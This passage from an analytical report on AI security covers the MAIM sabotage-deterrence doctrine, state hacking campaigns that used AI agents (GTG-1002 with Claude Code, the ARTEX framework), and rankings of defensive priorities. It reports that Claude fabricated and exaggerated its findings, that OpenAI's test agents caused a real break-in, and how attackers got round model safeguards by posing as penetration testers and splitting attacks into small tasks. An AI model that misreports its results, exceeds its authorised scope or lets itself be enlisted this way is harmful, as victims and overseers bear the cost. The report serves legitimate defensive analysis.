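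The suspicion would exist without the doctrine, but the doctrine might still make mistakes more likely, if officials who have spent years planning to sabotage a certain kind of project are quicker to think they have found one. That risk depends on whether governments adopt the whole package. A government can prepare sabotage by itself, in secret and fairly cheaply, while inspections need a rival's agreement, so the most likely version of MAIM has the threats but not the safeguards.

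Other critics complain that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without people, unlike present-day research, where people use AI as an assistant. Abecassis thinks recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if those projections proved wrong.

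Vagueness may be a bigger problem than speed. A laboratory will probably move from assisted to autonomous research one task at a time, and its own managers may disagree about when people stopped being in charge. A foreign spy would find it even harder to tell, because from outside, a data centre where AI systems are designing their successor looks much like one where they are answering customers' questions.

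Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter rivals. Their example is that no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how bad an attack would have to be before it responded with nuclear weapons. The example is of limited help for MAIM. Everyone can see when a power grid loses power, and a foreign government knows whether it is planning to cause this, whereas under MAIM a company might cross the line without its own government noticing. The example also depends on the fear of retaliation, while Hendrycks and Khoja say elsewhere that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation.

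A rival can also make its work harder to find by spreading it across many sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a paper on treaties that predates the MAIM paper, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect new training methods to let many data centres work together as one, so that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model. Companies with nothing to hide will probably keep using a few enormous sites, because these are more efficient. A government that breaks a ban would have good reason to use many small ones, and so would a government facing a threat to bomb its large data centres.

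Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hiding or protecting a project takes so much time and money that the rival falls behind in the race. This is fairly convincing for the next few years, because training one model across distant sites remains difficult, and a government that wants many small data centres still has to get the chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain, since few factories can make the best chips. But an attacker that has to find and strike 30 ordinary-looking buildings in several cities has a much harder job than Iran had, and would kill more people.

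### The danger of escalation

Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive one, and that stopping it is self-defence. They suggest that governments could regard a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. They think norms would change as officials came to understand the danger.

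Self-defence is a good justification for a strike on an AI project when the danger is real and close, but a much weaker one when there is a 20% chance that the project will become dangerous in three years. The target country's leaders might also sincerely believe that they were building medical software, or that they were the ones defending themselves. They would then regard the strike as an unprovoked attack on their territory and feel obliged to respond.

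The comparison with Iran's nuclear programme has become less reassuring since Hendrycks and Khoja made it in September 2025. Ten months later the United States was bombing Iran again, and Iran claimed it had fired missiles at an American company in a third country in response to a strike on a nuclear plant. The war had many other causes, but it is a reminder that the target of a preventive attack can retaliate against whatever it can reach, including data centres.

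The war is also weak evidence about whether a government would start a conflict over AI. Once Iran was under attack, it had little left to lose by hitting Amazon as well. China or the United States would be deciding whether to attack a nuclear power in peacetime, so R, the cost of retaliation in the model, would be far higher. If R is 5,000 instead of 200 and the probability of retaliation stays at 40%, the expected cost of a missile strike is 2,020. Even if the state is certain of the danger, the strike is then worthwhile only if the state puts the harm above 4,040.

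Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that this is why the early steps matter. A spoiled training run kills nobody, and the victim may take it for a bug. But it warns the victim of worse to come only if the victim realises it was sabotage, so a state that wants to send that warning has to give up some of the secrecy that made the method safe.

### Why strong security gets in the way

Most people who work on AI security want to make sabotage as difficult as possible. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. MAIM, by contrast, relies on each side being able to sabotage the other. A developer that reached the top of RAND's security scale would keep out the saboteurs who are supposed to restrain it, along with the spies whose access should reassure its rivals.

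Hendrycks and colleagues accept this consequence. They want developers to protect models from terrorists and criminals, but they reject the aim of keeping out a superpower. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise governments not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This would mean stopping around the middle of RAND's scale.

A hacker who can get far enough into a network to spoil a training run may also be able to copy the model's weights. A supporter of MAIM might even welcome the theft, because it narrows the lead that made the rival nervous. A company that has spent billions on the model won't welcome it, and neither will anyone who worries about what the thief will do next. The gap between a superpower's hackers and everyone else's may also shrink as AI tools improve, and then security weak enough to let in one government will let in others.

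But moving to very strong security has its own danger. Using the same invented numbers, suppose that a state puts the probability of harm at 30%. A missile strike today is worth 0.3 × 500 − 100 = 50. If the state expects its spies to find out the truth within a month, and nothing terrible can happen before then, it does better to wait and strike only if the danger is real, which is worth 0.3 × (500 − 100) = 120. Now suppose that the rival will finish moving its machines into a mountain next week, and that this cuts the chance of a successful strike from 50% to 10%. The benefit of a justified strike then falls from 500 to 100, so waiting is worth 0.3 × (100 − 100) = 0, and the state has to strike this week, before its spies find out the truth, or not at all.

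A country is in the most danger while its defences are half built. It could try to finish them before anyone notices, but tunnels and cooling plants are hard to hide. It could also protect everything before its research looks threatening enough for anyone to attack. This is a decent argument for starting early on security that takes years to build, but it doesn't help Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because rivals would then be unable to interfere.

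Inspections might help states reassure their rivals while keeping their secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that foreign inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave, without reading the model weights. Governments could start almost immediately if they agreed. Another idea is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside, so that they can run models for customers but can't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Most of the more technical methods need years of further research, and current chips may not withstand tampering by a state.

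Hendrycks and Khoja believe that governments won't accept inspectors without pressure, and that fear of sabotage could provide it. They may be right. Inspections would require each side to admit people from the country it most suspects of spying and show them which buildings matter.

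## State hackers using AI

Even a rich country's intelligence services have a limited number of hackers skilled enough to spy on or sabotage a rival. AI agents can now do part of these hackers' work. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude models to carry out most of an espionage campaign. A year later the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that can run similar attacks with almost any model. Anthropic could watch the hackers using Claude and close their accounts, but no company can do that to everyone who has downloaded ARTEX.

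### The campaign against 30 organisations

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries and got into "a handful" of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

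The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. They built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, so that each job looked harmless on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The lie was plausible because honest testers do much the same things. Their work is legal because the system's owner has permitted it, which a model can't easily check.

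Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

1. A person chose the targets and started the software.
2. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, several organisations at a time.
3. Claude looked for weaknesses and worked out how to use them. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened. A person decided whether to use them on the most sensitive systems.
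5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. A person approved what to take.
6. Claude wrote up the whole operation, so that another operator could continue it.

Anthropic found signs that the group then passed its access to other teams, who would stay in the victims' networks for longer.

### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people supplied about 4% or 5% of the working time, well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them. The company doesn't explain the difference,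 but it may have counted the time people spent choosing targets and building the software.

The people did little of the work, but they chose whom to attack and could have stopped the operation before each serious step. These percentages don't measure how much those decisions mattered.

Anthropic also argues that the speed of the requests, several per second at the peak, proves that Claude was working by itself. The speed does prove that nobody was typing them, but an ordinary scanning program is just as fast and has no intelligence. A better sign is that Claude took in a lot of data and wrote comparatively little text, as one would expect if it was reading stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

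Claude also often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully automated attacks. A false claim about which documents are important is harder to check than a password, and could waste an analyst's week.

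The hackers relied mostly on free, standard security tools, and their own programming connected these to Claude. Anthropic's description of the attack as "highly sophisticated" therefore seems a little generous, and a less capable group could imitate the operation. The attack was far from the autonomous cyber warrior of the Arizona workshop, because it depended on a connection to Anthropic's computers, where Claude ran.

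### How Anthropic caught the group, and what it left out

The hackers' lie worked for a while, but their sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, warned some victims and informed the authorities. The group had broken into several organisations by the time it lost its accounts. Anthropic later improved its filters for detecting hacking and began work on a system to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

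Security researchers complained that Anthropic published almost nothing they could check. When a security company exposes a hacking group, it usually lists the addresses of the group's servers and the digital fingerprints of its malicious files, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic listed neither, named no victims, and did not explain why it believed the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

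There are reasonable excuses for withholding some of the evidence. Fingerprints of standard tools would match thousands of legitimate security testers, victims often want privacy, and the most revealing evidence, the hackers' conversations with Claude, could teach the next group. But these excuses don't explain why Anthropic left out the server addresses or gave no grounds for blaming China.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the story, because it sells AI and its account ends by advising security teams to use AI for defence. But a company trying to show off would be unlikely to announce that hackers had talked its model into espionage by lying about who they were. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic describes. The ARTEX attacks a year later, which several other companies documented, make its account more believable, but readers have to take Anthropic's word that the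 Chinese state was involved.

### The Russia-linked campaign against Ukraine

Anthropic reported another state-linked campaign on 10 September 2026, in the same document in which it accused Chinese companies of distillation. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, says the hackers targeted Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats. They sent fraudulent messages, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts, using AI at nearly every stage.

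They also had AI build a system that detected when security software began to recognise their malware, then rewrote the code until the software no longer did. Researchers had already trained a program to disguise malware by the time of the 2018 Oxford report, but only as an experiment. When an antivirus company identifies a malicious program, the attackers normally need time to produce a new one. This system would shorten that time considerably.

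Anthropic said that the group's methods were consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group based in Russia. This is a cautious attribution, since one group can copy another's methods. The choice of victims also points to Russia, which has more reason than most countries to want Ukrainian officers' messages.

Anthropic added that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its report, often with people only supervising. This is weak evidence about hacking in general, because the report covers only operations that Anthropic caught on its own service and chose to write about. A hacker who asks a chatbot one question a week is less likely to be noticed, and the case would be less interesting to publish.

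### ARTEX, a free tool for running attacks

Companies often pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, which is called penetration testing. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer who calls himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a program that uses AI agents to do this work. The user states the target and the goals. A planning agent assigns tasks to worker agents, which carry them out with ordinary hacking tools and record what they find. The planner uses these records to choose the next tasks, and the cycle repeats until the agents reach the goal or a limit. Another agent writes the final report. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

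ARTEX doesn't include a model, so users connect it to one of their choice, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, or a Chinese model. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most popular on servers that attackers controlled. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the bureau's explanation that these models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude by claiming to do penetration testing, and eventually lost its accounts.

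The security company CrowdStrike reported on 7 October that criminals were using ARTEX. The next day, ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and said he had intended it only for authorised tests and had no part in the attacks. By then other people had copies. In late November the company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). A Chinese security company, ThreatBook, has since claimed ownership of ARTEX and sells a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to any attack.

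Nobody knows how many of the users are criminals or spies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that another security company, Censys, found 1,465 servers with ARTEX's control panel open to the internet, and that about 10% of them also ran at least one program that hackers commonly use. The users of the other 90% could also be criminals or spies. The count probably missed more careful users, because the control panel doesn't need to be open to the internet.

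### What the FBI warned about

The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, defence companies and many other organisations. Some gained administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. The bureau also said that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and websites for suppliers.

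IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that the warning does not identify any hospital or government department that attackers had definitely breached with ARTEX. The warning's firmest examples involve private companies. Attackers stole personal information about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and used it to try to get into the company's customers' Microsoft accounts.

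Some press accounts of the ConnectWise attack say that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers, while Microsoft says that they attempted to sign in to that many. Huntress, a security company, identified at least 162 customers that the attackers had compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

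iAfrica also gives CrowdStrike's figures for a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda. Along with Anthropic's case, these allow a rough comparison of attempts and successes.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known to be breached | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, with Claude Code | About 30 | "A handful" | Unclear, perhaps 10% to 20% |
| Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | More than 200 | At least 9 | 4% |
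| Storm-0940, with ARTEX, through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | 7% |

The true rates may be higher, because victims don't always notice or admit to a breach. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says that Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days, which is hard to reconcile with nine organisations unless CrowdStrike counted individual systems separately. Storm-0940 also had an advantage over the other groups because it had already compromised a supplier that its targets trusted.

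Just before news of the ConnectWise attack came out, Storm-0940 also tried to guess passwords at eight organisations. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports more than 151,000 failed attempts against 327 accounts in about five days, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. That is an average of about 460 wrong guesses per account. At the peak rate, the group could have made all the attempts in under an hour. The method is simple, and a system that locks an account after a few wrong guesses would stop most of it. Microsoft says that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but that the group still gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations.

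On 25 November Microsoft named more groups that had started using ARTEX. They include the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, and China's Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies and intercepted the calls of people in politics. Ordinary criminals use ARTEX too. South Korean police arrested seven people accused of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly by using ARTEX.

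Amazon's security team runs decoy systems that imitate AI services, and ARTEX agents sent records of their own operations to these decoys. In the largest operation, the agents searched for stolen passwords to AI services, and the campaign used those accounts to pay for the AI that searched for more. Amazon could not verify that the agents had achieved everything they reported. Its caution is sensible, because Claude often exaggerated when GTG-1002 used it.

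### The breach at the American spy agencies

On 24 November the *New York Times* reported that hackers had got into a computer system used by at least three American spy agencies. The agencies were the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses maps and images, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Analysts use the system to study public and commercial information, such as news, social media and satellite pictures. None of this is classified, but a record of the analysts' searches could show a foreign government what American spies are interested in and what they have missed.

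Nearly everything known about the breach comes from anonymous sources. The article, which also ran in The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), and later reports support some of the following claims much more strongly than others.

| Claim | Support as of 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hackers breached a system that the CIA and ODNI use | Several news organisations reported it from their own sources. The CIA declined to comment |
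| The breach also affected the NGA | Two unnamed people. The agency did not respond |
| Classified systems were safe | Unnamed sources, and an ODNI official who spoke to CNN |
| The hackers stole data | Unclear. Some unclassified information was exposed |
| The hackers used ARTEX | Unnamed sources. Neither the CIA nor ODNI has confirmed it |
| China was responsible | Two unnamed people, who cited early signs. Investigators don't know who did it |

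One of the reporters, Dustin Volz, wrote that the investigation was in its "very early stages", according to Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026). China's government rejected the accusation, according to TecnoAndroid's *CIA nel mirino di hacker con l'IA*. The government routinely denies such accusations, so its denial is weak evidence either way.

The sources described only one sign of Chinese involvement, the use of ARTEX. How much this proves depends on who else uses the tool. Suppose investigators would have put the chance that China was responsible at 60% before they knew about ARTEX. If Chinese state hackers were five times as likely as other suspects to use it, the discovery should raise that figure to 88%. If they were only one and a half times as likely, it should rise to 69%. The first ratio might have been reasonable in July, when ARTEX was new and its menus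 were in Chinese. By November there were versions in several languages, and North Korean spies and South Korean thieves were using them. The investigators may have better evidence that they haven't shared.

IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) reports that the FBI warned about ARTEX 11 days before news of the breach came out, a gap some headlines emphasized. Nobody has published the date of the breach itself, so the hackers may have got in before the warning.

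People have also connected ARTEX to other attacks on governments. Sources told the news site Nextgov that hackers had used it in a minor intrusion at the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command. The European Commission confirmed that it took some services offline because of an AI-driven attack it detected on 22 October, and press reports link that attack to ARTEX too. Investigators have not established who was responsible. Hackers also broke into an FBI database and US Department of Agriculture systems around the same time, but two sources told CNN that the FBI breach did not appear related to the CIA breach, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). Hackaday (2026) found nothing to suggest a coordinated attack.

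The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, is a reason to be patient about assigning blame. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own AI agents, which it had been testing. An investigator who considered only hostile governments and criminal gangs would have missed the actual source.

### Who can cut an attacker off

Anthropic could follow GTG-1002 because every request went through its computers. It saw what the hackers asked for, which organisations they were attacking and what Claude found there, and it could warn some of the victims. A company that runs a closed model can see a whole campaign if the hackers use no other model, whereas a victim usually sees only its own part.

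ARTEX users needn't rely on one company. The attacker who robbed the South Korean banks mainly used a DeepSeek model but also ran Claude Code and Grok, so no single developer would have seen the whole operation. ARTEX can switch providers automatically when the user reaches a limit with one. It also works with open-weight models stripped of their safeguards, and if the attacker runs such a model on his own machines, no provider sees the activity. Microsoft reported that no single provider can restrain ARTEX with its safety controls or see all of ARTEX's activity in its records, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026).

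Stolen accounts make attackers harder to identify. If an agent uses someone else's password to access an AI model, the provider will find an innocent customer's name on the account. Banning the account stops that attack but also cuts off the customer, who may not have known the account was stolen.

The developer of ARTEX had even less control than the model companies. Removing the program stopped new users from getting it from him, but every existing copy kept working. Anthropic's ban, by contrast, immediately cut off everyone using the banned accounts.

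This advantage is limited. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 only after the group had broken into several organisations, and the copiers of Claude quickly returned with new accounts after being banned. A banned group could also now switch to ARTEX and an open-weight model. The ban would then hinder the group only to the extent that Claude is more capable than that model, a gap that may be large for difficult attacks and close to nothing for guessing passwords.

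Other companies can still detect ARTEX from the victim's side. By default it does not hide its activity, and it sends bursts of varied requests faster than any person could. Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, and the security company Permiso reported that ARTEX and three similar programs all used the same disposable email service to register accounts, though nobody had programmed them to. A sudden increase in new users with addresses from that service is therefore a useful early warning, at least until attackers learn that defenders are looking for it.

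Careless attackers have also made investigators' work easier. The attacker in the South Korean case left his instructions to the AI and his session records in public folders for about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. In another case, Hackaday reports, thieves using a program called Cairn sent stolen data to a free public web page, where researchers could watch it arrive. Only three of the 50 requests stored there came from real victims. An experienced intelligence service is less likely to make such mistakes.

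### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

These attacks can move faster than defenders respond. Microsoft described one case in which an AI agent searched public code for passwords that programmers had left there by mistake, and five minutes later was taking secrets from a protected store in the victim's cloud account. An organisation whose security staff read their alerts the next morning would be too late to stop it. The three-hour intrusions in the FBI's warning leave a little more time, but not enough if nobody is on duty at night or on weekends.

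They also gain from attacking more targets. Suppose a team studies ten organisations carefully and gets into three. With AI it attacks 500 in the same time and succeeds 4% of the time, about as often as Vapor Panda. It now has 20 victims, although each attack is much less likely to work. This helps a thief who will rob anyone, but a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry would be better off with the 30% chance. Low success rates should therefore reassure a foreign ministry more than a small company, unless the ministry's suppliers are among the 20.

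AI also lets more people carry out attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said in November that criminals with few resources were now carrying out complicated attacks that had been possible only in theory. Google's investigators found ARTEX and similar programs while responding to break-ins at other organisations, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. Adam Marre, the head of information security at Arctic Wolf, told KSL's *Expert* that attackers had found orders of magnitude more software flaws in 2026 than the year before. He gave no figures, and his company sells protection against attackers.

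The attacks so far, however, have been noisy and unoriginal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that programs like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed", because they touch almost everything they find. They mostly exploit weak passwords, exposed keys and neglected websites, which organisations have known how to deal with for years. Because the agents probe so widely, defenders can also lure them with decoys. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを"完全解剖"* (2026), Microsoft found that planting decoys in a network reduced attack traffic and improved detection. One kind of decoy gives an agent false proof that it has succeeded, so that it stops. An agent that already tends to exaggerate its results is a good target for this trick, though a person might be suspicious of such an easy success.

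The noise an attack makes helps defenders only if someone responds to it. In one ARTEX attack, the intruders got into about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone noticed. Defenders therefore need software that can act as soon as it detects an attack, for example by suspending an account, and they must accept that it will sometimes suspend the account of an employee who is working late. The participants in Arizona had a similar worry in 2017, when they imagined defensive agents that mistook routine maintenance for an attack.

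Defenders use AI for slower work too. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to go through the records of the GTG-1002 campaign. In its new cyber strategy, the FBI promises AI tools that will analyse malware and help decide which victims to warn first, according to CyberScoop. Software makers can also use AI to search their own code for flaws before release, with full access to the code and as much time as they like, advantages that attackers usually lack. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the maker has written a working fix and customers have installed it, and attackers can use AI to search for victims in the meantime.

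For now AI probably helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers can adopt a new tool quickly while their victims have to change thousands of old systems. The advantage is largest against organisations that were already easy to break into. There is much less public evidence that AI helps anyone defeat a well-defended network. The breach at the spy agencies doesn't show this, since the system had to connect to outside websites and the classified networks apparently stayed safe. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that future programs may be built to stay quiet. Such programs would be most useful to spies, and defenders would lose the clearest sign they now have of an attack.

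## Which defences should come first

AI companies and governments can't pay for every defence at once. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities*, by 12 authors from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, ranked the options by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Experts gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, while a free online collection of security advice came first for cost-effectiveness. Governments have mostly started with the cheaper projects, such as writing guidance.

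### How the experts scored the projects

Researchers from Irregular and RAND interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop for 14 people: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants suggested more projects and scored each one for importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing attempts at each one.

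Participants scored importance from 1 to 5. Before averaging the scores, the researchers converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counted ten times as much as a 4. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If four groups already work on a problem, a new group gets credit for only one fifth of the value. This penalty is fair for writing a glossary, which the field needs only once, but less fair for research, where another team may succeed by trying something the others didn't.

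The conversion ranked deterrence first. Only one set of scores fits its average of 46.89: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2, from nine people. If one person had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to seventh. At least six other projects had a higher plain average of the original scores, including sharing government intelligence with AI developers, which 11 of 12 people scored 4 or 5. The experts clearly thought deterrence was important, but the scores are weak evidence that it matters most.

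### Why the two lists differ

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Hub for security tools and advice |
| 2 | Information and incident sharing | Specifications for the most demanding red-team tests |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Framework for managing the risks of AI agents |
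| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI might attack the computers it runs on |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Information and incident sharing |
| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights | Analysis of how AI hacking could affect society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard vocabulary |
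| 10 | Framework for managing the risks of AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

Information sharing and the framework for AI agents appear on both lists. The researchers created the information-sharing item by merging three projects, none of which made both lists by itself. Auditing methods did score well enough for both. They came second for cost-effectiveness, but the researchers left them off the published list, which made room for background checks in eleventh place.

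The hub's average importance was 8.75, less than a fifth of the figure for deterrence. It ranked higher on cost-effectiveness because the formula's denominator was nearly 70 times larger for deterrence. One or two volunteers could start the hub with a page of links and notes on what each tool is good for, whereas only a government can adopt a deterrence strategy. The cost-effectiveness ranking is therefore probably more useful to a small charity, and the importance ranking to a finance ministry.

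Neither list shows which projects to start first. Confidential computing and the tamper-proof module scored very badly for cost-effectiveness, but hardware takes years to develop, so a developer who finishes all the cheap projects before starting on the hardware may get it too late. The lists also have no separate items for keeping poisoned text out of training data or protecting data centres from missiles.

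### The authors' commercial interests

Irregular sells red-team tests, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments. Its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two authors, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. All three could profit if people followed the advice.

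*AI Security Priorities* declares these interests. RAND gave the declaration to reviewers who had no financial stake in the recommendations, and asked them whether the method favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the advice. Their review was a serious check, but it could not change who had taken part in the study. The researchers recruited mainly through professional networks, and half of the workshop's participants came from industry, which would receive much of the intelligence and public money that the study recommends. Irregular doesn't sell the project that came first on either list, which is somewhat reassuring.

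### Deterring theft and sabotage

Under the proposed strategy, the American government would decide in advance how to respond if another state stole a model's weights or sabotaged an AI company. It would keep the detailed plan secret and publish a short, deliberately less specific warning. The suggested responses include sanctions and diplomatic penalties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues envisage sabotaging rival projects.

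A foreign government can't currently tell how Washington would react to the theft of a private company's model. If officials improvise a response after each theft, they take on the risks of retaliation without having prevented the theft.

A strategy requires no new technology, but the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies would have to agree on it, and no office is in charge of getting them to agree. Researchers outside government could help prepare by working out proportionate responses and checking which of them the law allows. The strategy would cost the public little at first, but if another state ignored the warning, companies that trade with that state would bear some of the cost of sanctions.

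The government's record may make the threat less credible. In June 2026 it held back from blacklisting DeepSeek and many other Chinese companies, but in October it imposed sanctions on Linwei Ding's apparently defunct start-up. A foreign intelligence service might conclude that Washington punishes companies only when doing so carries little risk. A warning also deters only thieves who expect to be caught, and publicly naming AI models as strategic assets could help other thieves choose what to steal.

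### Sharing information about attacks

Banks, hospitals and energy companies already exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres. *AI Security Priorities* recommends one for AI. Developers would report attacks and near misses, and the centre would remove commercial secrets and warn the other members. The government would add intelligence about foreign hackers. Membership fees could cover the running costs.

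Developers have good reasons to hesitate. Competitors who cooperate too closely may break antitrust law, and a company that admits to a breach may be sued. The study therefore suggests legal protection for honest reports and strict rules on who can see them. The centre would also hold a list of its members' weaknesses, so a spy who broke into it would not need to find those weaknesses himself.

Speed matters more in AI than in most industries because a flaw in today's models may be irrelevant in a few months. A rough warning the same day is therefore more useful than a thorough report the following year.

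Classified warnings are useful only if somebody at the company is allowed to read them. This is one reason the study recommends government background checks for some AI staff, which would examine their finances, foreign contacts and possibly mental health treatment. North Koreans have used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get remote jobs at American companies, which suggests that some employers should first verify applicants' identities.

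AI developers already share some information with the government. Late in 2026, AI companies told American officials about weaknesses their models had found in encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA then told agencies to upgrade their most sensitive systems, and to isolate and monitor any they couldn't fix at once. Officials said the discoveries posed no immediate, widespread threat.

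### Who pays for the strongest security

*AI Security Priorities* estimates that a developer could use private money to reach SL3 on RAND's scale in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. SL5 would take at least five years and need government support, because only a government can offer counterintelligence or a site it already guards for nuclear work.

There is also an economic argument for public money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secure facility costs $100 million. It saves the developer an expected $40 million in stolen work and everyone else an expected $200 million by keeping the model from a hostile state. The developer won't build it, although its total benefit is more than twice its cost. A subsidy of a little over $60 million would make it worth building for the developer.

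But only the developer knows how much it would gain. A company that would gain $90 million can claim $40 million and let taxpayers pay the difference. The government could avoid this by requiring the same security from every developer, so that none loses business to a careless rival. Developers and their customers would then pay. But a government can't sensibly require protection that nobody yet knows how to build, so research on SL5 will probably need public money first.

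Partnerships of this kind often last more than 20 years, while a leading model may fall behind its rivals within two. A government would therefore do better to spend on buildings, guards and research that can serve many models than on protecting any single model.

### What governments had done by late 2026

Bengio and colleagues noted that most measures for managing AI risks were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some into law.

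The United States has already enacted much of what supporters of an NSA "playbook" wanted. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the NSA's director to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states, including which parts of the supply chain would help a rival most. Developers do not have to follow the guidance. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) goes further by requiring the Defense Department to adopt a security policy for the military's own AI.

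The playbook was still a proposal in January 2026. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write it. FedScoop reports that the bill has sponsors from both parties. In a separate Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, Senator Mark Warner has proposed better tracking of AI incidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the hardware they run on against cyberattacks. The European Commission can demand documents and information from these developers.

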